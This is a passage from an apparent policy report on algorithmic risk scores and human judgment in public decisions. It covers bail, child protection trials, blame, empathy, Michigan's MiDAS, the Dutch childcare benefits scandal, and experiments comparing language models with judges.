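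The judge jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, so the researchers had to estimate that 14 of the 80 would commit misconduct if all were released. They compared judges of different leniency, whom the courts assigned to cases more or less at random, as in New York. Suppose the misconduct rate among released low-score defendants is 14.5% for judges who release 80% of them and 16% for judges who release 90%. Extending the line to a judge who releases all of them gives 17.5%, or 14 of 80. The estimate depends on that extension being right, but the researchers got similar results when they extended the line in other ways.

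On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

These better judges would have been hard to identify beforehand. They were similar to the other judges in political affiliation, years of experience and leniency, and they overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. The one notable difference in background was that far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

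The difference seems to come from how the judges used private information. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' release decisions from the recorded facts. The better judges outperformed this model of their decisions, which suggests that they used helpful information outside the record. The other judges did worse than the model of their decisions, as Goldberg's psychologists did, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

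Angelova and colleagues found several signs of this noise among the weaker judges:

- They gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to facts that predict a lot.
- After a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more low-risk people. This did not detectably reduce misconduct.
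- They more often required defendants to pay money for their release. The better judges more often set conditions such as treatment for addiction or counselling.

In a survey about money bail decisions, weaker judges placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race than better judges did. The better judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. These patterns suggest what good judgment involves in bail decisions, but they don't prove that teaching weaker judges to ask about money and mental health would improve their decisions.

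Although 90% of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm, a benefit agency can't assume the same of its caseworkers. The algorithm predicts almost exactly what bail law tells judges to consider, whereas a caseworker may have aims that no model predicts. But the agency also can't assume that its caseworkers are like the other 10% of judges, and it can't use years of service to identify those who are.

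### How a recommendation changes the blame for a mistake

Advice can change a decision without giving the official new information. Kentucky bail judges could already see defendants' risk levels before June 2011, when state policy also began recommending against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. If judges responded only to the prediction, adding a recommendation based on the same risk levels should not have changed their decisions.

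Lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by about 50% in low-risk and moderate-risk cases compared with high-risk ones. The new policy also required judges to look at the risk levels, which may explain part of that rise. Albright estimated that judges had already used these levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk judges could see without a computer.

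Albright argues that a mistake has milder consequences for a judge who followed a recommendation. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge shares the blame with whoever designed the recommendation. The data fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the state wanted them to do.

The same incentive could lead a caseworker to make a decision she thinks is wrong. Suppose software recommends refusing Lind's advance, but the caseworker believes there is a 70% chance that refusing would be a mistake. If she refuses wrongly, she can point to the software, so she receives 1 unit of blame. If she ignores the advice and pays wrongly, she receives 5 units.

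expected blame for refusing = 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

expected blame for paying = 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

A caseworker may follow the software's advice to refuse a claim she thinks should be paid, because refusing protects her. If wrongly paying and wrongly refusing had the same consequences for her, she would pay. Her decision would look like automation bias in the agency's statistics, but training her to spot the software's errors would not help, because she has already spotted this one.

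Recommendations may have a similar effect in agencies. Albright cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where the release rate fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the missing recommendation caused.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Some of the best evidence on what happens when officials receive a score in their daily work comes from child protection agencies. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025; full analysis in the February 2026 version) describes a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. A hotline there takes reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The next weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discuss the reports and decide which families to investigate, choosing about 30%.

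The tool scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The model used records, mostly of the family's earlier contact with child protection, but no information about the new allegation. Staff could have looked up nearly all of this data themselves, and they knew what went into the score. Their managers encouraged but did not require them to consult the score.

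In a 17-month trial that began in November 2020, a computer randomly selected which households' scores the teams could see. The trial covered 4,681 children, and families kept their assignment if someone reported them again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records, which are a better test than the agency's own files because hospitals keep them independently.

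Children whose scores the teams could see had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068, where *p* is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect). An index that combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which meets the threshold (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. All six fell, though none significantly on its own. The share of children in the worst 1% on the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%.

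The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. They seem to have chosen better within each level of risk. Children they decided not to investigate went on to have less serious hospital records than similar children in the control group. When the teams investigated, the agency recorded an injury to the child in about 11% of cases instead of 6%.

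The teams' notes offer some evidence of how the score helped. When a score was available, teams mentioned siblings and custody about 4 percentage points more often, and they used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" about 4 points more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summed up the family's history, so the team could ask what had changed. A high score might reflect three old reports that the agency had already investigated, and a child with a low score might live with a new adult whom no record mentions.

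#### Differences between groups

In the trial, gaps in harm narrowed by 50% to 80% between Black and other children, Hispanic and other children, girls and boys, and poorer and better-off children. None of these changes is statistically significant at conventional levels, so they could be due to chance. Earlier versions of the study reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to an error in how the statistical software handled the comparison.

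The evidence on who gets investigated is also thin. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, the two rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

#### The algorithm on its own

Grimon and Mills conclude that staff with the score did better than staff or the algorithm alone. The trial directly supports only the first comparison, that staff did better with the score than without it (augmentation). The algorithm did not decide on its own whether to investigate any group of families, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others regardless of the score. The researchers therefore used the control group, where staff decided without the score, to estimate what would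 have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores.

| | Staff investigated | Staff did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would investigate | Actual outcome | Actual outcome, improved by an assumed amount |
| Algorithm would not investigate | Assumed no worse than the actual outcome | Actual outcome |

Both assumptions favour the algorithm. The first is that skipping a family that staff thought worth a visit does no harm, and the second is that the algorithm's extra visits always help. Even so, staff with the score did slightly better than the algorithm unless each extra visit had an implausibly large benefit. The difference is too small to rule out chance, so the trial suggests synergy but does not establish it. An algorithm that predicted which children would benefit from a visit, rather than which would be placed in foster care, might also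 have done better.

### Other evidence from child protection

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes another randomised trial, which covered 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors there decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Those who saw a risk score next to the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided more services for them. Little changed for lower-risk children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

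This looks like a more direct response to the score than in Colorado, where teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. It also makes it more important that the score is right, because taking a child from its parents is one of the most drastic things a public body can do. A fall in later reports is a good sign but an imperfect measure of harm, because children in foster care live with different adults and different people are in a position to report suspected maltreatment. In Colorado, the number of new reports barely changed while hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell, so the two measures do not always change together.

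A larger study without random assignment found much smaller effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, analysed about 130,000 records from a county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see the score only in morning sessions. With the score, teams investigated slightly fewer low-risk referrals and more often chose a less intrusive kind of investigation. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not change, and the effects were concentrated in the first months. Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the development of the Colorado tool, had reason to hope for larger effects.

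An agency should not count on the 21% reduction in injuries estimated in Colorado, because that estimate is uncertain and the effect of a score can fade as staff return to their old routines.

### Why the bail study and the child protection trials differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues tested for synergy by comparing bail judges who had the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone, whereas the child protection trials tested for augmentation by comparing staff who had a score with staff who did not. The bail judges may also have achieved augmentation, meaning that they decided better with the advice than they would have without it.

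The settings also differed in ways that could have made staff more useful in Colorado. The most important difference is probably that the Colorado teams had the new allegation, which the model did not have and which often settles whether the law permits or requires a visit. Bail judges also had information that the algorithm lacked, but most of them used it badly. Information that only staff have therefore seems to help much more when it is plainly relevant to the decision than when it consists of impressions.

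Staff also knew what the score covered, which probably helped. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that it summarised a family's history and did not measure every future risk. They had a simple reason to depart from it when the history didn't fit the new report. A caseworker given a score based on an unknown mixture of 200 facts can't tell whether it already includes the surgeon's letter about Lind's second operation.

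The Colorado teams also had to agree on a decision, whereas a bail judge decides alone, with no colleague to question why an out-of-state address should matter. Grimon and Mills could not compare teams with individuals, but they compared larger teams with smaller ones. They found no clear difference in harm to children, though some gaps between groups narrowed more in larger teams. These results are only suggestive because the county had not assigned people to teams at random.

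The teams did not have to use the tool, and it displayed a score without recommending a decision, so they could ignore a high score that reflected only old problems. The drawback is that staff may stop using the tool, which could be one reason the effects faded in the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied.

Neither the Colorado trial nor the Northampton trial varied these features one at a time, so neither tested what happens when an agency copies only the Colorado software and gives it to caseworkers who decide alone in three minutes.

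### Judging before seeing the advice

In Colorado, one team member read out the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score. This order makes the score less likely to anchor the discussion. It also suits Lind's claim, because a caseworker who sees "high fraud risk" first may read her hospital stay as an excuse.

People can also become reluctant to change a judgment once they have made it. In several of the medical studies by Campagner and colleagues, clinicians gave a diagnosis first and then kept it when the machine correctly disagreed. The police experiment suggests the same danger, since officers welcomed advice that agreed with them and discounted advice that didn't.

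A reasonable compromise is to have the caseworker record the decisive facts, a provisional answer and how sure she is before seeing the machine's advice. If the advice differs from her answer, she has to say which fact explains the difference. There is no direct evidence that this works better than showing the advice at once, so the agency should try both on files with settled answers.

### Score or recommendation

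Albright's results suggest that adding "approve" or "refuse" to a score will move decisions towards the recommendation, even when it tells staff nothing new. This is useful if the agency has good evidence that the recommendation beats its staff's judgment, but dangerous otherwise. A recommendation also involves a policy choice that a score does not. Software that estimates a 60% chance of repayment could recommend approving or refusing a payment, depending on how the agency weighs an unpaid debt against leaving a family without food.

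Some agencies go further and make it harder to depart from a high score. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a similar child protection tool. The county's human services department emphasises that screeners can always treat the score as one part of a wider judgment (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). But at the highest scores for foster care risk, 18 and above, a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Their paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even where they needed that approval, so requiring approval doesn't have to make staff follow the tool automatically.

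The value of a rule requiring a visit depends on how staff already use the score. In the Colorado control group, where staff could not see the score, children who scored 20 but whom staff did not investigate later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A compulsory visit might have protected some of them. When staff could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, so a compulsory visit would have added little.

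An agency should therefore show staff scores before it introduces recommendations. Once it has found out in which cases staff misuse the scores, it can add a recommendation or an approval step in those cases only.

### Highlighted facts

Software can also show the facts behind a score. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how child protection staff in a Colorado county use such tools, describes a team that had about five to ten minutes for each referral and spent much of that time working out which facts made abuse more or less likely. Showing those facts on one screen could leave more time to weigh them.

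The evidence that explanations improve decisions is weak. Explanations did not raise the police officers' trust, and the tool in the Colorado trial did not explain individual scores. Highlighting can also lead staff to count a fact twice. If a screen shows a high score and highlights in red the three earlier reports that produced it, a caseworker may treat the reports as additional evidence.

Highlighting what the score leaves out may be more useful. For Lind, the screen could show that the estimate of her return to work uses her age, trade and work record but no medical evidence dated after March. The caseworker would then know that the surgeon's June letter is new information, and where to find it. This follows the Colorado practice of teaching staff what the model covers, though nobody has tested it separately. Each fact on the screen should link to its page in the file so that staff can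 check it in seconds.

### Reasons for overrides

In the bail records, judges who made good overrides and judges who made bad ones departed from the algorithm about as often and for similar defendants, so an agency can't tell good overrides from bad by counting them. It needs to know what information the official had that the software lacked. The override form should therefore require a specific fact and its source, such as "surgeon's letter, 4 June, second operation planned", and not accept "professional judgment" as a reason.

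If staff must give reasons only when they override the machine's advice, refusing Lind might take one click and approving her a paragraph, which gives a tired caseworker a reason to refuse. The agency should ask for one decisive fact whichever way the caseworker decides. This takes perhaps a minute per case and may produce stock phrases, so a supervisor should compare a random sample with the files. The Colorado teams took notes on every referral, with or without a score, but the trial can't show whether the notes improved their decisions.

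### Time

Nearly all the tool's benefit in Colorado came from complicated referrals. It reduced the harm index by about 0.11 standard deviations when teams talked for at least 15 minutes, but had almost no effect when discussions were shorter. The gains were also concentrated in cases where the notes expressed uncertainty or the child had recently been in hospital. This suggests that the score is most useful when staff have time to think about what it leaves out, but it doesn't prove that longer discussion caused the improvement, because teams talk longer about harder cases.

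The tool did not significantly change how long the teams talked. If an agency buys such a tool to save staff time and cuts the minutes per case in advance, it would therefore remove a condition under which the tool seemed to work. If software does save time on simple files, the agency should spend that time on complicated ones.

### Protection from blame

Child protection teams can face more blame for failing to investigate than for investigating needlessly. If a child dies after a team decided not to investigate, the case may be in the newspapers, while a needless investigation harms a family that few people will ever hear about. Haim and Vaithianathan point out that this already pushes agencies to investigate too much. A high score on file adds to that pressure, because anyone who reviews the case afterwards will ask why the team ignored it.

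An agency can reduce the part of this pressure that it creates itself. It can state in writing that it will judge decisions by what the caseworker knew at the time, and that following the software's advice is no defence if the file plainly contradicted it. After a serious mistake, reviewers should examine the decision the same way whether the caseworker followed the advice or overrode it. To limit hindsight, they could read the file up to the moment of decision before learning what happened next. The agency should review some harmful refusals as seriously as harmful approvals, since a caseworker who hears only about wrongful payments will learn to refuse.

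None of the studies tested such a policy. The case for it rests on Albright's finding that officials respond strongly to a recommendation that gives them no new information. If they do so because they fear blame, a better screen will not change their behavior.

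## Whether decisions about people need empathy, and how to provide it

A caseworker who is protected from blame can depart from the software's advice, but she still has to judge when a case deserves leniency. Rosa Lind's form arrived eleven days late, and someone has to decide whether a stay in hospital excuses the delay. A common objection to AI in public administration is that a machine should have no part in such decisions because it lacks empathy.

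### Empathy, compassion and mercy

Empathy means understanding another person's situation from that person's point of view. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone thinks and feels, from emotional empathy, which is sharing some of those feelings. Compassion is concern for someone who is suffering and a wish to help, and people can have it without sharing that person's distress. Mercy is the act of treating someone less harshly than a rule permits or requires. A caseworker may understand how frightened Lind is and still refuse her, while another may waive the deadline without feeling anything.

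The objection that AI lacks empathy contains four separate arguments:

- Software feels nothing, so it can't care what happens to Lind.
- Software misses what matters in an unusual life, because it works from forms and past cases.
- The state owes people who face a serious loss a hearing before someone who can be moved by what they say.
- Only a person who has to answer for the decision should set a rule aside.

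Each needs its own test. Better information might cure software's blindness to unusual lives, for example, but it wouldn't make software answerable to anyone.

### The case for empathy in administration

*Empathy in the Digital Administrative State* (Ranchordás, 2022) makes the fullest legal case for empathy in decisions about people. People make mistakes on government forms, especially when they are ill, poor, old or bad with computers. A clerk could sometimes overlook a first mistake, but software can do so only if somebody has programmed it to. Ranchordás proposes that agencies should have a duty to consider the claimant's point of view both before and after a decision. Before it, they should design forms and software for people who struggle with them. Afterwards, they should forgive honest mistakes in limited circumstances, for instance by accepting a late form, allowing more time for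 evidence, or taking on the burden of proving what their software has flagged. Ranchordás doesn't want officials to decide by emotion or to make exceptions routinely.

One of Ranchordás's examples is close to Lind's case. A mentally ill veteran of the Korean War had 120 days to appeal against a refusal of benefits and filed 15 days late. In *Henderson v. Shinseki* (2011), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that courts need not enforce that deadline rigidly, because the scheme exists to help veterans make their claims. An official could reason from the law's purpose in the same way without feeling sorry for anyone.

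*Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) favours automation but argues that people still need empathy. Automated decisions may be more accurate, more consistent and easier to correct than human ones, and US administrative law could mostly accommodate them. But people would lose the chance to talk to an official who listens and acknowledges their situation. Coglianese rejects a "right to a human decision" because it would preserve human errors and because many human decisions show no empathy. His alternative is a right to human empathy, which agencies could provide through staff he calls "empathy workers" in *Empathy in an Automated State*, published in The Regulatory Review.

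### Empathy favours the near and the appealing

The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them, because people feel most for those who are close, attractive or similar to themselves. Bloom describes an experiment in which Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment to make her more comfortable. Participants could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children with greater need. About a third of those told to stay objective did so, compared with about three quarters of those told to imagine how she felt. Bloom prefers compassion guided by reasoning, which can also take account of the other children on the list.

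Ranchordás could reply that administrative empathy means considering several points of view rather than identifying with one person. But the participants who favoured Sheri did roughly what people are taught to do in empathy training, so that training would also have to teach caseworkers to think about the people still waiting in the queue.

Ranchordás also cites Didde Cramer Jensen and Line Pedersen, who found that officials' empathy often depends on people's attitude towards them. Lind may therefore get more understanding if she is polite than if pain has made her short-tempered. Other researchers worry that officials feel empathy mainly for people who share their background.

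Claimants also cannot count on meeting an empathic official. Coglianese cites a 2011 study of the 15 busiest judges in one US disability benefits office, whose rates of granting claims ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Some of that gap is noise, but it still suggests that people in need could not rely on the office for compassion.

Automation could help by giving staff more time for people. Another study that Coglianese cites found that US federal employees spend on average only 2% of their time communicating with anyone outside their agencies. However, agencies often use the time saved for something else. Ranchordás describes MiDAS, a fraud detection system that allowed Michigan's unemployment agency to cut more than 400 workers. The agency then left over 90% of calls to its help line unanswered. If an agency justifies a system by saying that staff will have more time for the public, it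 should budget for those hours before it signs the contract.

### Kind words from a machine

There is no good evidence that current AI systems feel anything for the people they write to, but they can write replies that readers find compassionate. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 participants across four experiments read descriptions of personal experiences and compared replies to them. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of selected members of the public and of trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI.

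These participants judged replies to other people's troubles. Research in healthcare has a similar weakness. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) reviews experiments whose raters included medical students and people standing in for patients, and most of these studies measured empathy with a single question about a written reply.

People value a message less when they are told it comes from AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people rated advice written by a language model or by humans, with authorship labels that were sometimes false. They rated the model's advice about half a standard deviation higher in quality than the humans' advice, whatever the label. An AI label lowered ratings of emotional empathy by about a fifth of a standard deviation and ratings of quality by about a quarter, which was less than the model's advantage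 in quality.

An agency can't avoid this penalty by adding that a caseworker took part. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* compared advice labelled "human", "AI" and "human + AI". Readers found the "human" advice more empathic than the "AI" or "human + AI" advice, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and saw no difference between the other two.

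The effect also occurs in people who receive a reply to something they wrote themselves. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, call the devaluation of AI responses a key challenge for using AI to give emotional support. According to USC, the researchers' university, recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) found that people choose to receive human empathy even though they rate AI empathy higher. An agency could keep the benefit of the better prose by hiding that AI wrote it, but that would deceive people who depend on the agency.

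All these experiments measure the wording of replies, which doesn't show whether a decision is compassionate. A language model could write to Lind, "I am so sorry to hear how much pain you are in", whether it was approving her claim or refusing it because the form was late. A curt letter that accepted the form would help her far more than a kind refusal. An agency that measures satisfaction with its letters could record an improvement while its decisions stay as harsh as before, and a warm refusal might even discourage people from appealing.

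Software's lack of feeling is a real loss to the many people who want somebody to care, but it doesn't necessarily make its decisions worse. That depends on whether the software takes account of the right facts.

### What software fails to notice

Michigan's unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, is a strong example of software that misses what matters in a person's life. It falsely accused about 34,000 people of fraud and didn't distinguish deliberate fraud from mistakes on a form. Its multiple-choice questionnaires gave people no room to explain what had happened, and the wording could lead them to admit fraud by accident. Many notices went to old addresses or to online accounts people had stopped using, so the 30 days for an appeal had often passed before anyone read them. The state could then take money from people's wages and tax refunds.

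Ranchordás reports that 93% of the accusations made without human review were wrong, although the figure is 85% by another count. When an official was involved, 44% were wrong. Human review apparently removed many errors, but officials still missed many others. Neither the software nor the officials had the accused person's account of events.

Newer systems can process such an account. A language model can pick out a hospital stay from a message Lind typed in her own words. Software can also find needs that people overlook. Coglianese describes a US Department of Veterans Affairs model that predicts which veterans are at high risk of suicide. One of the department's psychiatrists said trained experts were "no good" at this task.

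The argument therefore applies to some systems and not others. An agency can test whether it applies to its own by taking closed files in which an unusual fact decided the case and checking how often the software and the caseworkers each find that fact. Neither will find a fact that was never recorded, and many people mention such facts only when asked.

### A hearing before someone who can be moved

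In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people on welfare an oral hearing before it stops their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it made the right to a hearing depend on three factors: how much the person stands to lose, how much the procedure would reduce errors, and what it would cost the government. Coglianese points out that automation would do well under this test because it could reduce errors at lower cost. But the test leaves out the value of being listened to. Research on procedural justice has found that whether people see a decision as legitimate depends partly on how officials treated them.

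"Someone who can be moved" can mean a person who feels something or a person who can change the decision. An official who feels for Lind but has no power over the outcome gives her half of what she came for. Having empathy workers listen while a separate system decides has this weakness. At the least, the listener should be able to suspend the decision and send it back with the new facts.

A hearing can also make a decision less accurate. In the studies that Grove and colleagues combined, formulas outperformed people by a wider margin when interviews were used. An official can reduce this risk by using the hearing to establish specific facts, such as the dates of a hospital stay, and recording which of them changed the result. An inarticulate or angry claimant is then more likely to get the same decision as a charming one.

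### Sympathy and the law in two experiments with judges

It is harder to say whether a decision-maker who can be moved emotionally makes better decisions. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges heard a simulated appeal by a military commander convicted of helping others commit war crimes. In some versions he regretted the violence and had since worked for reconciliation, while in others he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His character after the war was supposed to have no bearing on his guilt. The researchers also varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction.

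When the earlier ruling supported the conviction, all the judges upheld it for the unrepentant man, but 40% did for the repentant one. Posner and Saran ran the language model GPT-4o 25 times on each version, and it upheld the conviction in 96% of runs for the unrepentant man and 100% for the repentant one. Like law students in a previous experiment, GPT-4o followed the earlier ruling and showed no significant response to the defendant's character.

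Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should consider this too. In its reasons, GPT-4o mentioned the man's work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. So a model can mention a fact about a person's life and still give it no weight.

Sympathy did have an effect in four of eight further tests, which gave newer models the full documents, but in one of those four the model was harsher on the repentant man. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed subtle cues because they had to give it summaries of the longest documents. But the details of the man's character were in the facts and legal briefs, which it read in full.

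*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A driver had badly injured his passenger, whose pain and disfigurement a court valued at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law would let her receive the full amount. Some judges had to use a fixed rule, which applied the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to use a flexible standard, which applied the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The researchers took this to be the state where both people lived.

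GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. This time, sympathy for either side had no significant effect on the decisions of GPT-5 or the judges.

#### Error or justified mercy

One interpretation is that the judges simply made mistakes. Some confused the states where the parties lived, and two people with identical claims could have received very different sums. In the war crimes case, three judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own decisions, which GPT-4o never did.

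On the other reading, many judges were trying to do justice. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. The shortfall was 17 percentage points under the flexible standard and 8 under the fixed rule. This fits the idea that judges thought the cap unfair to a disfigured woman and departed from it where the law gave them discretion. Posner and Saran doubt that the standard had only one correct answer. If they are right, some of the "errors" were legitimate uses of that discretion.

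Each reading probably holds for some judges. In one version, the fixed rule clearly required the cap and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party. Only about a third of the judges given that version applied the cap. Discretion can't explain that result, but it is based on only a few judges, because the 61 were spread unevenly over eight versions. Leniency towards the woman also came at the driver's expense, since he would have had to pay about half of the $750,000 himself.

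Posner and Saran argue in *Judge AI* that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge, because it decided cases the way students did, and few people would want students as judges. That inference is weak because experience can teach bad habits as well as good judgment.

Neither experiment can settle the question for an agency. The judges had an hour or less and no colleagues to consult, and their decisions didn't send anyone to prison or cost anyone money. Both models are old by late 2026, and running one model repeatedly is more like asking one person many times than asking many people.

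More important than any of these limits, the researchers made sympathy legally irrelevant, whereas the words "good reason" in benefit law make Lind's illness relevant. A system that follows that law strictly must therefore consider her hospital stay. Whether a legalistic system is harsh depends largely on whether the law it applies allows for such circumstances.

### Who should answer for an exception

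The argument that somebody should answer for a decision is strongest in cases the law did not foresee. Setting a rule aside spends public money and treats one person better than others in the same position, so somebody should have to justify it. In a 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner said that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision. Posner would want a human to decide close cases so that people could argue about the choice.

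But the judges in the war crimes experiment also gave reasons that hid what had moved them, and none mentioned sympathy. Officials are answerable less because their stated reasons are honest than because others can overturn their decisions, question them or remove them from the job. Officials could be answerable in the same way for mercy that software carries out. If a minister decides that everyone in hospital on the deadline gets 30 more days, the minister answers for that policy, and a program can apply it to every file. A person has to decide individual cases only where no such policy fits.

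### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In a scandal over childcare allowances in the Netherlands, people at every level could have shown mercy but did not. From 2005, parents could claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare, but had to pay part of the cost themselves. The tax authority paid the allowance in advance, and it often came to thousands of euros a year.

From 2013 the authority used a risk model to score applications, and sent those with the highest scores to staff for checking. The model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018, according to the parliamentary report that Ranchordás quotes. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who checked these files did not learn why the scores were so high. Other families came under suspicion without the model, because investigators who suspected a childcare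 agency of fraud sometimes stopped the allowance for all its customers. In 2014 they did this to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven.

The recovery rule was the harshest part. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority demanded the whole year's allowance back. Suppose childcare cost €22,000, of which the allowance covered €20,000, and a mother could prove only €1,500 of her €2,000 share. She had shown that €21,500, or about 98%, of the cost was genuine. Under a proportionate rule, she would have repaid about €455, but the authority demanded €20,000. It also decided that many parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary instalment plan.

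In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's own legal specialists, advised that it had acted improperly towards the Eindhoven families and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman made a similar recommendation that August. Senior officials did not act on Palmen's advice. Their regular reports covered volumes, targets and performance indicators, but not what was happening to the families.

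Parents who went to court usually lost. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held for years that the law required full recovery. In October 2019 it reversed its position and allowed the authority to reduce the amount, although parliament had not changed the wording of the law. The parliamentary committee later concluded that the courts had helped sustain a ruthless application of the law "over and above what was prescribed".

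Ranchordás puts the number of families at more than 20,000, and the government has since recognised over 40,000 parents as victims. More than half of the families had immigrant backgrounds. Some families lost their homes or went bankrupt, marriages ended, and some parents lost custody of their children. The government resigned in January 2021.

Ranchordás presents the scandal as an example of how automation removes empathy from government. The record only partly supports this. The model influenced, in a discriminatory way, which families came under scrutiny. But politicians wrote the strict law, officials chose the strictest way to apply it, and judges approved their choice. All of them were capable of compassion, and requiring a person to make the final decision would have changed little.

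The scandal came to light largely because of people who dealt with the parents directly, including their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, along with two members of parliament and several journalists. So it doesn't show that compassion is useless, either. The officials who set the policy mostly saw totals. People seem to have needed contact with the families to feel compassion, and that compassion had an effect only when it reached someone who could change the rule.

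A better machine would not have solved the problem by itself. A model trained on court rulings from before October 2019 would have learned that full recovery was correct, and one built to apply the law strictly would have applied it without exception.

### Hardship clauses that staff can use

A hardship clause legally allows officials to depart from a rule when applying it would be unreasonably harsh in a particular case. The Dutch parliament added one to its benefits law in 2020. Such a clause does little if officials need a director's signature to use it, or if their manager asks about every waiver but never about a refusal.

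An agency can let each caseworker waive a deadline, or a debt up to a set amount, and require a second signature for larger debts. The caseworker should record which fact made the result too harsh and where it appears in the file, as for any other departure from the usual outcome. The rule granting this authority should describe the kind of result it is meant to prevent, such as losing a home over a minor error, because a closed list of excuses would leave out cases nobody thought of.

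These powers cost money, and they bring back some of the noise that fixed rules remove. The agency can limit the noise by turning repeated exceptions into rules. If caseworkers waive 600 deadlines in a year because people were in hospital, the agency should extend the deadline for everyone in hospital and let software apply it. Caseworkers then keep their discretion for rarer situations, and patients who didn't think to ask for an exception get the same treatment as Lind.

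### Hearings before the harm

An appeal a year later is little use to someone who has already lost a home. For decisions that could do serious and lasting harm, the hearing should come first, with payments continuing until it has taken place. The factors in *Mathews v. Eldridge* suggest a rough test, which is to hold a hearing if

chance that it changes the result × harm of a wrong decision > cost of the hearing

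Suppose wrongly stopping a disability benefit does £6,000 of harm, hearings change 5% of such decisions, and each hearing costs £150. The expected gain is £300, so the hearing is worthwhile. A hearing over a £40 late fee would not be. The formula assigns no value to the other 95% of hearings, in which people are at least heard, so an agency that accepts Coglianese's argument should also hold hearings whose cost slightly exceeds the expected gain.

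Holding 2,000 hearings a year would require nearly four full-time staff, assuming each hearing takes three hours including preparation. An agency can spare that staff time more easily if it has automated its simple claims.

### Forgiving honest mistakes

In 2018 France gave people a right to make a mistake in good faith the first time they deal with a particular rule. They can correct the error without a penalty unless the administration proves bad faith. The right does not generally cover late filing, so it would not help Lind. Ranchordás notes that little is known outside France about how well the right works, and warns that it may promise too much.

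Dutch courts have also become more flexible about deadlines. In 2020 the Council of State accepted that special circumstances can excuse a late appeal, in a case where a government website had put the notice under an inconspicuous tab.

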